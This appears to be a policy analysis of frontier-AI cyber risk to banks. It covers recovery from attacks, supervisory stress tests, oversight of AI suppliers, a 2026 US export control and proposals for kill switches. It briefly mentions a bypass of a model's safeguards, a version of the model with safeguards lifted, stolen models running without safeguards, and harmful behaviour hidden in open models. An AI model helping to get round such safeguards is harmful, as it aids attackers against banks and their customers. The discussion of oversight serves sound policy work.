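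Many small banks already have something close to a shared defence, because they buy their main banking system from the same few suppliers. If a supplier runs the system for 300 banks, it can install a patch once and protect them all, and supervisors can learn more from one conversation with the supplier than from 300 questionnaires. But a faulty patch would also disrupt all 300 banks at once. The supplier should therefore try urgent patches on a few banks first and be able to reverse them, even if that leaves the others exposed for a few more hours.

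## Restoring services after a successful attack

Some attackers will get in before a patch exists, however well banks and software makers share the work. *Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability, Bank chief warns* (Wise) quotes Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, as saying in December 2025 that nobody can simply take cyber risk "off the table". The Bank had evidence for this from CBEST, a programme in which specialists attack a firm using current attackers' methods. Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026) notes that the CBEST findings published in January 2026 revealed gaps in firms' defences, some of them foundational.

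A bank may also have to recover from a faulty patch. In a letter to Parliament (*Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*), Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey advised firms to plan for a lasting increase in how often they patch their systems.

Recovering from an attack can take longer than most depositors would wait for their money. After recent attacks on British companies, Jaguar Land Rover stopped making cars for five weeks in 2025, at an estimated cost to the country of £1.9 billion, and Marks & Spencer took no online orders for about six weeks, according to The Independent's *Cyber attacks ‘tipping point’ warning issued after Harrods and M&S targeted*.

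### The order of recovery

Staff first isolate the systems the intruder has reached, and they may also disconnect the bank from payment systems and other firms. They need to disconnect enough to keep the intruder from moving further without stopping services that still work.

Next the bank works out which data it can trust. Investigators look for the moment the intruder arrived, because any backup made after that may contain hidden malicious software or false records. An older backup is safer, but if the intruder got in three weeks ago, a backup from before then lacks three weeks of transactions. The bank can avoid part of this loss by reinstalling its programs from the makers' originals and taking only account data from a recent backup, after checking the data against outside records such as the payment system's.

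Staff then rebuild on equipment that the attacker could never reach. They start with the log-in system, because anyone who controls it can get back into everything else. They issue new passwords and encryption keys. They also fix the vulnerability the attacker used, because otherwise the same exploit will work on the new systems.

Critical services come first. A bank might restore account balances, card payments and large transfers in the first days and leave new mortgages for later. Even a critical service may return in reduced form, such as transfers only to existing payees.

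Before payments resume, the bank has to reconcile its records with those of other firms. A payment sent an hour before the attack may be missing from the restored data, and the bank could send it twice. Finally, the bank reconnects, which requires other firms to believe that its systems are clean and its records correct.

### Backups, vaults and bare metal

An ordinary backup is a copy that the bank's administrators can reach over the network, so an intruder with an administrator's log-in can often delete or encrypt it. Many banks also run a standby system that copies every change within seconds and takes over if the main one fails. It works well after a fire or a power cut, but it copies any damage an intruder does.

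A protected data vault keeps copies of a bank's data on systems isolated from the main network, and nobody can alter the copies for a set period. *Cyber recovery*, a guide from the storage vendor Everpure, includes a step for checking these copies before anyone restores from them. The bank also needs clean machines to restore the data to.

Bare-metal recovery means rebuilding critical services from clean copies on systems independent of the bank's main technology. The name refers to computers with no operating system installed. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit research organisation, defines a similar capability that covers only essential functions in a minimally viable state. The definition excludes switching to a running standby and restoring selected files.

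| Attack | Ordinary backup | Protected data vault | Bare-metal recovery using a vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder deletes files on a few servers | Survives, if the intruder missed the backup | Survives | Survives, but the bank rarely needs it |
| Ransomware encrypts the main systems and connected backups | Fails | Data survive, but the bank needs clean machines | Survives |
| Intruder controls administrators' accounts and core systems | Usually fails | Data survive, but the bank has nowhere safe to run them | Survives, if the new systems share no log-ins with the old |
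| Intruder quietly alters records for weeks | Works only with a copy from before the changes | Works only with a copy from before the changes | Restores the service, but not the correct records |
| Intruder steals data | No help | No help | No help |

Recovery is hardest when an attacker alters records unnoticed, because the backup vault then preserves the false records. Suppose a bank keeps 30 daily copies and an intruder started changing payees' account numbers 40 days ago. Every copy contains errors, and the bank has to find them by comparing its records with those held by others.

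Officials and journalists don't always mean the same thing by "bare metal". The October Reuters article by Anand and colleagues described independent systems that can "kick in" when the main ones fail, which sounds more like a separate standby. Breeden's June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), treated a completely separate standby and a quick rebuild from bare metal as alternatives. A standby can take over within minutes, but the bank has to pay to run and update a second system all year and keep attackers out of the link that supplies its data. A rebuild takes hours or days, but can start on machines that hold nothing an intruder could have altered.

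### What British and European supervisors want

In the same speech, Breeden compared a cyberattack with a financial failure. When a bank runs out of money, deposit insurance pays its customers, and the largest banks have debt that can absorb losses so their services continue. Nothing comparable exists for a bank that has plenty of money but no working systems. She asked whether key firms should have to build one of the two recovery options, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions.

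She was more definite in Bangkok on 15 October, when Cyprus Mail reported her saying it was no longer enough "to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through". She wanted the industry to consider bare-metal options for core services "end-to-end across the financial system". Her greatest worry was an attack that paralysed a systemically important bank or a piece of core infrastructure. Planning end to end makes sense because a bank that has rebuilt its payment software still can't pay anyone if the settlement system, or a supplier that both depend on, is down.

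British authorities have not made this a requirement. In July the Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms and authorities should revisit their "deep cyber recovery capabilities", according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). Sources told Anand and colleagues that supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine bare-metal plans and planned to work with them rather than impose new demands. The Bank's consultation on cyber risk, promised in the summer, is open until 26 February 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the consultation clarifies how existing requirements apply and adds no rules. Bailey has made the same case internationally as chair of the FSB, in a letter that mentions restoring critical systems from bare metal, SiliconANGLE reported.

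The ECB has made written demands on recovery as part of the action plans due in October. Buch calls regularly tested backup, failover, restoration and recovery arrangements essential. She suggests exercises for scenarios such as destructive attacks, broad break-ins through previously unknown flaws, and the loss of a cloud service. She doesn't mention bare metal, but DORA already requires a bank that restores backups on its own systems to use equipment physically and logically separate from the source. Euro-area banks are therefore legally required to do part of what British banks are discussing voluntarily, though DORA doesn't require them to keep a complete second set of critical systems.

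### Impact tolerances, and a bank that can't reconnect

British firms must set an impact tolerance for each important business service. This is the longest disruption a firm may allow before it causes intolerable harm to customers or threatens the firm or the financial system. Each firm chooses its own limit and, since the end of March 2025, has had to be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Mondaq's *Cyber resilience in financial services* notes that 2026 is the first full year under this regime.

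The length of an outage can be a crude measure of its harm, since an hour without payments does more damage on payday than on a Sunday. In October 2025 the authorities published good practices they had seen, mostly at large firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) explains that the most mature firms set tolerances for the value and volume of affected transactions as well as for time.

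The Financial Policy Committee has a separate tolerance for payments and settlement across the whole system. It broadly expects payments to go through by the end of the day they are due. A bank can therefore stay within its own tolerance but exceed the committee's, which is the one that matters for financial stability.

A hypothetical bank allows at most 48 hours of disruption to corporate payments. At 08:00 on Tuesday its staff discover an attack and disconnect the bank. Their last clean copy of the data dates from 20:00 on Monday.

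| Hours since discovery | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tuesday 08:00 | The bank disconnects |
| 36 | Wednesday 20:00 | The payment system runs again on independent equipment |
| 48 | Thursday 08:00 | The impact tolerance expires |
| 60 | Thursday 20:00 | Outside specialists finish testing the new systems |
| 72 | Friday 08:00 | The payment system's operator and other banks agree to reconnect |

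The technology team has finished 12 hours early, but the restored records are missing the 60,000 payments the bank processed between its last clean copy and the discovery of the attack. The payment system's operator can supply the missing entries. Of these, 600 don't match what customers say they ordered. If each takes ten minutes to check, ten people need ten hours, and they can work while the outside specialists test the systems. Other banks will not accept payments from the bank until they have seen the results of both the checks and the tests. Corporate customers wait 72 hours, a day longer than the tolerance allows, and every payment due on Tuesday is late under the system-wide tolerance.

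Changes in procedure would have saved more time than better computers. If the specialists had started testing parts of the new system at hour 24, while staff were still rebuilding the rest, they would have finished by hour 48. If everyone had agreed beforehand what evidence would be enough, the decision might have taken two hours instead of 12. With both changes, the bank would have reconnected after 50 hours, still slightly too late.

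A limited connection could close the remaining gap. Suppose 200 large payments make up 70% of the value due. From hour 36, the bank could send these through a separate channel, with each receiving bank confirming the details by phone. Most customers would still be waiting, but the most dangerous part of the disruption would be over. A tolerance set in terms of value as well as hours would give the bank a reason to prepare the separate channel.

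The G7's cyber experts published good practice on reconnection in 2025, and CMORG has been defining a process for British firms. In this example, an agreement on evidence would save ten hours and require no new equipment.

### What the exercises have found

Authorities can test cyber risk by adding the losses from an attack to a financial stress test or by examining how firms respond to one, according to *Cyber risk stress testing by authorities for the banking sector* (Financial Stability Institute, 2026). The ECB and the Bank of England have concentrated on how firms respond.

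The ECB tested the cyber resilience of 109 banks in 2024. The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks strengths and gaps* describes a scenario in which every preventive measure failed and an attack badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Most banks only answered questions and supplied documents, but 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and prove that it had worked. The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. Two years later, Buch was still urging banks to deal with open findings from the test, so at least some of the weaknesses it exposed remain now that models like Mythos Preview have increased the danger.

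The Bank of England's tests are voluntary and focus on how a disruption would spread. In the 2022 scenario, an attacker with an insider's help changed payees' details at two firms at once to redirect payments, according to the regulatory newsletter FIN (2023). The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* includes the lesson that firms should plan both to reduce the harm, for instance by giving customers credit, and to find another route for payments. The Financial Policy Committee revised its tolerance for payments after this test.

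The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which banks and other large institutions use. It included three variants of an attack on settlement: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. The Bank published the findings in July 2025. FIN reports that participants had mature response capabilities but did not fully understand the Committee's tolerance or how a disruption could lead to financial instability.

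Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that some banks chose to process no transactions during the disruption, because processing only some would have made reconciliation harder. Stopping all transactions simplifies a bank's own recovery but makes the disruption worse for everyone else. Other banks thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some customers' payments ahead of others. The FCA replied that prioritising payments that protect financial stability is unlikely to break those rules, and that sticking rigidly to the order of submission is more likely to. The FCA's reply removed an obstacle to prioritising payments, but only for banks that can identify their most important payments during an attack.

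The Bank also found that firms need to understand their options for disconnecting and reconnecting, including whether they could keep a reduced connection. Customer relationship managers, who may be the first to tell other firms about an incident, did not always know the sector's response plan.

Sector exercises rehearse coordination between firms. The 2018 exercise involved 29 firms and simulated a long outage at a global bank (Data Protection Report, *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise*, 2019). The 2022 exercise involved 50 firms over two days. The Bank of England's 2024 exercise used a harsher scenario, in which an infrastructure failure required a total shutdown and restart of the sector. In October 2026, CMORG simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

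The G7's exercise on 18 May 2026 simulated a large attack in all seven countries at once. Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors practised coordinating their response, according to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The announcement calls the exercise a success but lists no weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, went wrong.

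Supervisors are only now adding frontier AI to their tests. The Bank of England's 2026 stress test, launched in April, uses a cloud outage, and the Bank will report its findings in summer 2027. According to Business Quarter, the Bank will use a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test and planned a December 2026 exercise on how authorities would handle several such incidents at once. If the 2027 test takes as long as the current one, its findings will arrive in summer 2028. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk within two years, so many will have to prepare before they see the findings. The Bank could publish urgent lessons after each workshop instead of waiting for the full report.

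### Who pays, and whether banks could share

Sources told Anand and colleagues that independent recovery systems are expensive to build and maintain, but no authority has published an estimate of the cost. Banks would pay most of it, and some of the burden would reach their customers and shareholders. *Bank of England Warns Financial Firms to Invest* (Faridi, 2026) reports the Bank's view that firms must continually commit substantial resources. A recovery system costs money every year because its programs, keys and staff skills go out of date.

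If building recovery capacity is voluntary, banks will probably build too little, because much of the benefit goes to others, as with other defences. A requirement would be easier to justify for only the few banks whose outages would stop payments across the country than for every bank, because others benefit most when those few recover.

A shared recovery system looks attractive because few banks should need it at the same time. Suppose ten banks would each pay £60 million a year for their own system, or £600 million in total. A shared system large enough to run two banks might cost £180 million, or £18 million for each of the ten.

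The saving depends on banks failing at different times. If one flaw in common software disables five banks, three of them have to wait, and somebody has to decide which. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. A small shared facility would run out of capacity in that situation, and one big enough for all ten banks would lose much of the cost advantage.

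A shared facility would also be a valuable target, since an intruder who damaged it would weaken ten banks' last defence at once. Hosting it with a large cloud provider would add another dependency. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason not to rely on a single provider of critical software.

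Banks can use a common design for recovery facilities while each keeps its own. In 2015, American banks created Sheltered Harbor, a non-profit body whose members store critical account data every night, each in its own protected vault. The data is in a common format, so another firm can read it if the original bank can't. Banks could likewise write and test rebuilding instructions together and pool specialist staff, but keep separate equipment and keys. This would save less than sharing one facility, but a single attack would be much less likely to prevent every bank from recovering.

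### While a large bank is offline

A large bank that can't send payments may still receive them. Money then builds up in its account at the central bank, and the banks waiting for payment run short. In 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York stopped it from delivering government bonds and collecting payment for them, but it still had to pay for the bonds it received. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it more than $20 billion overnight.

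After a cyberattack, central banks can lend to the disabled bank or to the banks waiting for its money, keep settlement systems open later, and stop further payments into an account that can't send money out. Lending requires collateral, however, and a bank without working systems may be unable to identify or deliver it. Banks can reduce this problem by placing collateral with the central bank in advance. The central bank also has to judge whether the borrower is solvent while the borrower's records are unreliable, so it may have to rely on the last trusted accounts and lend for only a few days at a time.

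Lending to a bank doesn't help its customers buy food while its services are down. Breeden cited Power Banking, a programme Ukraine launched in December 2022, as an example of one bank taking over another's basic functions. The programme uses generators and backup communications to keep a network of branches from different banks open during power cuts. It shows that competitors can cooperate under extreme pressure, but a power cut leaves a bank's records intact. After a cyberattack, the bank stepping in would also need to know who the other bank's customers are and roughly how much money they have.

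A recent copy in a common format could supply both, and the second bank could limit losses from errors by capping withdrawals. Suppose the disabled bank has five million customers, and each may withdraw up to £200 against yesterday's balance. If 1% of them withdraw £200 that they had already spent, the loss is £10 million. The disabled bank could repay the second bank and later recover some of the money from those customers. The banks would need to agree before an attack on the limit and on who bears the loss.

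## Supervisors and the AI developers beyond their reach

A supervisor can order a bank to patch faster or to rebuild its payment system, but it usually has no say in when an AI developer releases a model or what safeguards it has. Supervisors' powers come from banking law, which covers firms with a banking licence, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't have one. If the ECB thought a model's safeguards were too weak, it could press banks to stop using the model for important work, but criminals could still use it to attack those banks.

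Supervisors therefore influence developers mostly through what banks buy. They can require banks to get certain contract terms and prepare exit plans, and European and British law lets authorities oversee suppliers on which many financial firms depend. These powers apply to the developer as a supplier to banks, so they are poorly suited to cases where the main worry is what people outside the banks do with its product.

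### Contract terms and exit plans

DORA lists the terms a bank must obtain from any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The bank and its supervisor must be able to inspect the supplier, the supplier must help during an incident, and the bank must have enough time to move elsewhere when the contract ends. A developer that refuses these terms loses the bank's business. The Bank of England told Parliament in July that it expects firms to manage risks from the suppliers that support their important services, and to plan for a supplier's systems being compromised.

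This gives supervisors limited influence over developers. A large developer earns little from any single bank, so it may prefer to keep its standard terms. Many banks use a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. Even a bank with a good contract can negotiate only the terms of the service it buys. It might get 90 days' notice before the developer retires a model, but it can't stop the developer from selling the next one to other customers.

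An exit plan sets out how the bank would carry on without the supplier. Switching AI models requires retesting as well as connecting the software to the new model, because staff have written and tested their instructions around the old model's behaviour. Suppose a bank uses one model for 40 tasks and needs three working days to retest each task on a replacement. Four teams working in parallel would take 30 working days, or six weeks. The bank should therefore decide beforehand which tasks come first, and test the replacement on those while it still has the old model.

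### Regimes for critical suppliers

Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can jointly designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities start with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the four criteria they then apply: the damage a large failure at the supplier would do, the importance of the firms that use it, how much those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

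In Britain, the Treasury decides which companies to designate as critical third parties. The FCA's *Critical third parties* explains that the Treasury generally follows the regulators' recommendations but can also designate a company without one. In April, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury designated four cloud and technology companies three months later.

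| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three supervisory authorities, jointly | The Treasury |
| Main test | The four DORA criteria | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the system |
| First designations | 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, from 13 July 2026 |
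| Anthropic or OpenAI | Not on the list on 2 December 2026 | Not among the first four |
| Effect | Risk analyses, reporting duties, inspections and recommendations | Resilience rules for services that matter to the whole system |

Google is on both lists and develops frontier models, but the authorities designated its cloud business. No company that mainly develops AI was on the European list as of December, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, though he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects one to be on the list "sooner rather than later". The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) allows for more designations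 over time.

Andries also said that AI companies were interested in joining. They wouldn't have to wait, because suppliers can apply for designation themselves, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. A developer might apply because a bank could more easily justify buying from a supplier that authorities already inspect.

### What designation would allow

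A developer designated under DORA would have to analyse its risks every year, report to the authorities and admit inspectors. If it withheld information or refused an inspection, the lead overseer (the authority in charge of that supplier) could fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a developer with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, the fine could reach $1 million a day.

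The overseer has less power to make the developer follow its advice. It can recommend better security, for example, and disclose publicly that the developer has refused. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service, but this might hurt the banks more than the developer if the banks have no replacement ready. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the EU list includes some European subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

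British regulators can make and enforce rules for critical suppliers, but only for their services to the financial sector, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). They could ask a designated developer how it would recover from an outage in a model that banks use, but they would have much weaker grounds to object if it sold a new model to the public.

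Both regimes select suppliers by how much financial firms depend on them, so they could miss the developers that worry supervisors most. A developer whose model is excellent at breaking into networks, but that has few bank customers, would probably not qualify. Designation could still help with attacks as well as outages, because an overseer could inspect how well a developer protects its models from theft, and a stolen model would run without the developer's safeguards.

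Suppliers already on the list have also had outages. Reuters reported that a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October, and that Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. The regime can't fairly be blamed for these, because supervision began only in 2026. But PayTechLaw puts the three authorities' staff for this work at about 30, fewer than two for each of the 19 suppliers, though national authorities also lend people to the inspection teams.

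The Bank of England has also pointed out that some suppliers matter to many firms but are too small to designate. For these suppliers, supervisors have to rely on each bank's own contracts and exit plans.

### The export control of June 2026

A foreign supplier can suddenly become unavailable. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control forced the company to cut off foreign users of that model and of Claude Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted. Crisanto and colleagues explain that the US government was worried that a way round Fable 5's safeguards could let people use the model to find software flaws. The Commerce Secretary later allowed 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the control after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass, and foreign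 users regained access on 1 July.

Accounts differ on who lost access. Crisanto and colleagues mention foreign users, whereas the ESRB wrote that Anthropic had to suspend the models for all customers to comply. The exemption for 100 American organisations supports the ESRB's version, at least for Mythos 5, because they would not have needed an exemption if only foreign users had lost access.

Few banks could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, so the interruption probably did little damage to banking services. It did more harm to cyber defence. The ESRB reported that it effectively halted Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for cyber defenders, which many European organisations had joined only ten days earlier.

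A similar order could be much more disruptive once banks depend on a model for their daily work. Suppose a bank uses one to sort 2,000 security alerts a day, and its staff can sort only 600 by hand. After 19 days without the model, 26,600 alerts would be unsorted, and one of them might be a real intrusion.

A contract offers little protection, because a supplier can't promise to disobey its own government. A second American model would have been enough in June, when the order covered only Anthropic's products, but not if the US government had restricted every model of that class. An open model on the bank's own computers is a safer fallback, since nobody abroad can switch it off. It would probably be some months behind the best closed models, so the bank should test regularly whether it still catches the important alerts.

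In June the US government quickly restricted access, which no bank supervisor could have done. But it did so by nationality, which is a weak indicator of what a user intends to do, so the restriction also excluded a European bank searching its own code.

### European dependence and Chinese models

British banks had trouble getting access to Mythos even before the export control. In late May, Bailey said Anthropic was willing to let them try it but that there appeared to be a political hold-up, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says*.

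The ESRB expects such problems to continue. It counts only one prominent developer with headquarters in the EU, the French company Mistral, and most of the others are American or Chinese. It thinks governments could treat frontier models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and control their export as they once controlled encryption. It also warns that a government could use access to models as a bargaining tool or make developers withhold their most advanced features from foreign banks. If investors concluded that European banks were poorly defended, the banks might have to pay more for funding and could lose business to other regions.

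The ESRB doesn't estimate how likely or costly this would be, and the June control lasted less than three weeks. Still, European banks could lose access even if Washington intends no harm to Europe. In June, Washington acted because of a weakness in a safeguard.

The ESRB sees the AI Act as one possible response. The Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developer is based, and places extra duties on the most capable ones. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But withdrawal from the European market wouldn't stop attackers elsewhere from using the model, and it would deprive European defenders of it, much as the American export control did. The Act is more useful for making a developer test its model and reduce the risks before selling it in Europe.

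American supervisors have been asking banks whether they use Chinese models. One likely concern is data, because a bank that uses a Chinese company's online service sends its information to a firm subject to Chinese law. A bank that runs an open Chinese model on its own computers avoids this, but it may not be able to detect harmful behaviour that someone trained into the model. It might also have to replace the model quickly if the US government banned it.

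These concerns can conflict for an international bank. Many capable open models come from Chinese developers, so a European bank that adopts one to protect itself from American export controls may have to defend the choice to its American examiners. It could reduce the problem by using the Chinese model only in Europe, but it would then have to maintain and test two systems.

### Bailey's letter to the G20

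Bailey has asked governments to deal with what supervisors can't. As chair of the FSB, he sent a two-page letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting of 31 August and 1 September. He warned that many countries still lack safeguards governing how developers build, release and deploy advanced models, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. He asked countries to prioritise what the FSB (2026) summarised as "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment".

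Bailey had made a similar case in July, when his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* pointed to the Bank's calls for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment. In August he justified an international approach by saying that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). If Britain delayed a dangerous model and another country didn't, criminals could use it from there to attack British banks.

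Ministers can change the law, so Bailey chose the right audience. But the FSB's summary doesn't specify which tests a model should pass, who should run them or what should happen if it fails. A government could support "safe and responsible" release without changing anything. A usable protocol would need at least a test, an independent tester and an agreed consequence. For example, if a model could break into a well-defended test network, its developer might have to give software makers access a month before releasing it to the public.

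The FSB promised less itself, saying it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". The Record reports that this work includes examining how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence.

### The call for a kill switch

A month later Bailey published an article alongside a report from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, presented it as a call for a means of shutting AI down. The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) doesn't mention a kill switch. It quotes him as wanting thorough testing before and after deployment, lessons from incidents and near misses, and then "credible points of intervention". The two accounts are consistent if Bailey wants someone to be able to halt a model when tests or incidents show it is dangerous.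 But neither Popowicz's headline nor The National's account identifies who that would be.

The choice of operator determines what a kill switch could do.

| Possible operator | What it could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Use of a model on servers it controls | Copies of open or stolen models |
| Government | A developer's service or sales, by legal order | Models outside its jurisdiction and copies already in circulation |
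| Bank | Its own AI agents | An attacker's agents |
| Stock exchange or market authority | Trading | A cyberattack on a bank |

A developer can shut down its own AI service, and a government may have the legal power to make it do so. Bank supervisors usually can do neither, although they could warn the government when they see the same model used in attacks on several banks. Someone would then have to decide within hours whether to shut the model down. They would need to know whether banks were using it to defend themselves, because a shutdown might stop the attack but also deprive them of that defence. The developer could avoid this by blocking suspicious accounts first, or by keeping verified defenders connected.

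Breeden also told a conference in June that the Bank was considering, with other authorities, whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. These safeguards would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Market authorities have halted trading before, so this would be a smaller step than giving anyone the power to halt a frontier model.

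Bailey wrote that regulation was not "the right place to start", though a more formal framework "may well emerge" over time. But a point of intervention is only credible if a developer has to obey. Without a law or a binding agreement, a developer could reject a test result that threatened an expensive launch.

### Whether financial authorities should press for safeguards

Financial authorities have good reason to speak up before a developer releases a model, because the damage may fall on the system they are responsible for. The Record mentions a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial infrastructure's hard drives and restoring the systems could take years. Supervisors also know which suppliers many banks share, and a developer might not. A mistaken release can also be permanent, since nobody can recall an open model once people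 have copied it.

The first opposing argument is that parliaments gave central banks independence for a limited set of tasks, which don't include judging software for the whole economy. Also, if a central bank declared a model safe and criminals then used that model to rob a bank, the central bank might share the blame at a time when depositors needed to trust its word. The FSB acknowledges such a limit on its role when it refers to its "mandate and expertise".

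But asking a government to require tests is different from approving a model. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can make recommendations to anyone, including a developer, though a developer wouldn't have to follow them. This lets it press for safeguards without claiming any power over releases. The objection is much stronger against a supervisor that wants the power to block them.

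Few bank examiners could tell whether a model's safeguards would resist a skilled attacker, but specialists such as Britain's AI Security Institute can. Financial authorities could leave that judgment to the specialists and contribute their knowledge of the financial system, for example by providing a realistic simulated payment system for the tests.

The objection that delay hurts defenders is harder to answer. If a model is delayed a month for everyone, banks wait a month longer for the best tool for finding their own flaws, and attackers may turn to another model, as they could when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Delay helps defenders if vetted ones get the model first, and Bailey told Parliament in July that some restriction was an "important component of managing the risks". He also warned that safeguards on widely released models are not always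 reliable. A staged release therefore seems better than delaying the model for everyone or releasing it to everyone at once, as long as the early group includes banks and software makers outside the developer's country.

Some critics think Bailey's approach is too slow. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee complained that the Bank and the FCA were exposing the public to "potential serious harm" by taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. The National also quotes Alexi Drew, an AI specialist at a technology consultancy, who argues that governments missed their chance to stop dangerous AI and so have a greater duty to legislate now. She was talking about autonomous weapons, which involve different harms and users, but her argument about timing also applies to open models that can be used to attack a bank.

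### Replies from governments and developers

The American response so far relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September, the day before Bailey's article appeared, President Trump said that AI executives had agreed to voluntary standards and to "independent auditors" who would check whether systems work as intended. According to The National, leading companies also said they would work to stop their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways, and Trump was considering a ten-member board to police AI safety. Outside auditors could supply some of the testing Bailey wants. But the promises aren't a reply to his letter, and they give foreign supervisors no say.

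Bailey's wish for a global approach has met more resistance. Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*, citing Politico, reported in late November that Trump had rejected any global oversight of the large American AI companies. In the same report, Bailey compared managing AI to raising children, who need limits as well as the chance to do things. He asked for more international testing and for access to the American companies' newest models. He also supported Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to give AI a central place in Britain's strategy ahead of its G20 presidency. Britain could use the presidency to put model testing on the agenda, but it couldn't make the United States agree.

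On 2 December, European officials discussed measures closer to their own powers, after hackers had stolen around €100 million from the French lender Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. Reuters didn't link the theft to AI. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches. Supervisors could enforce such deadlines on banks regardless of what AI developers release.
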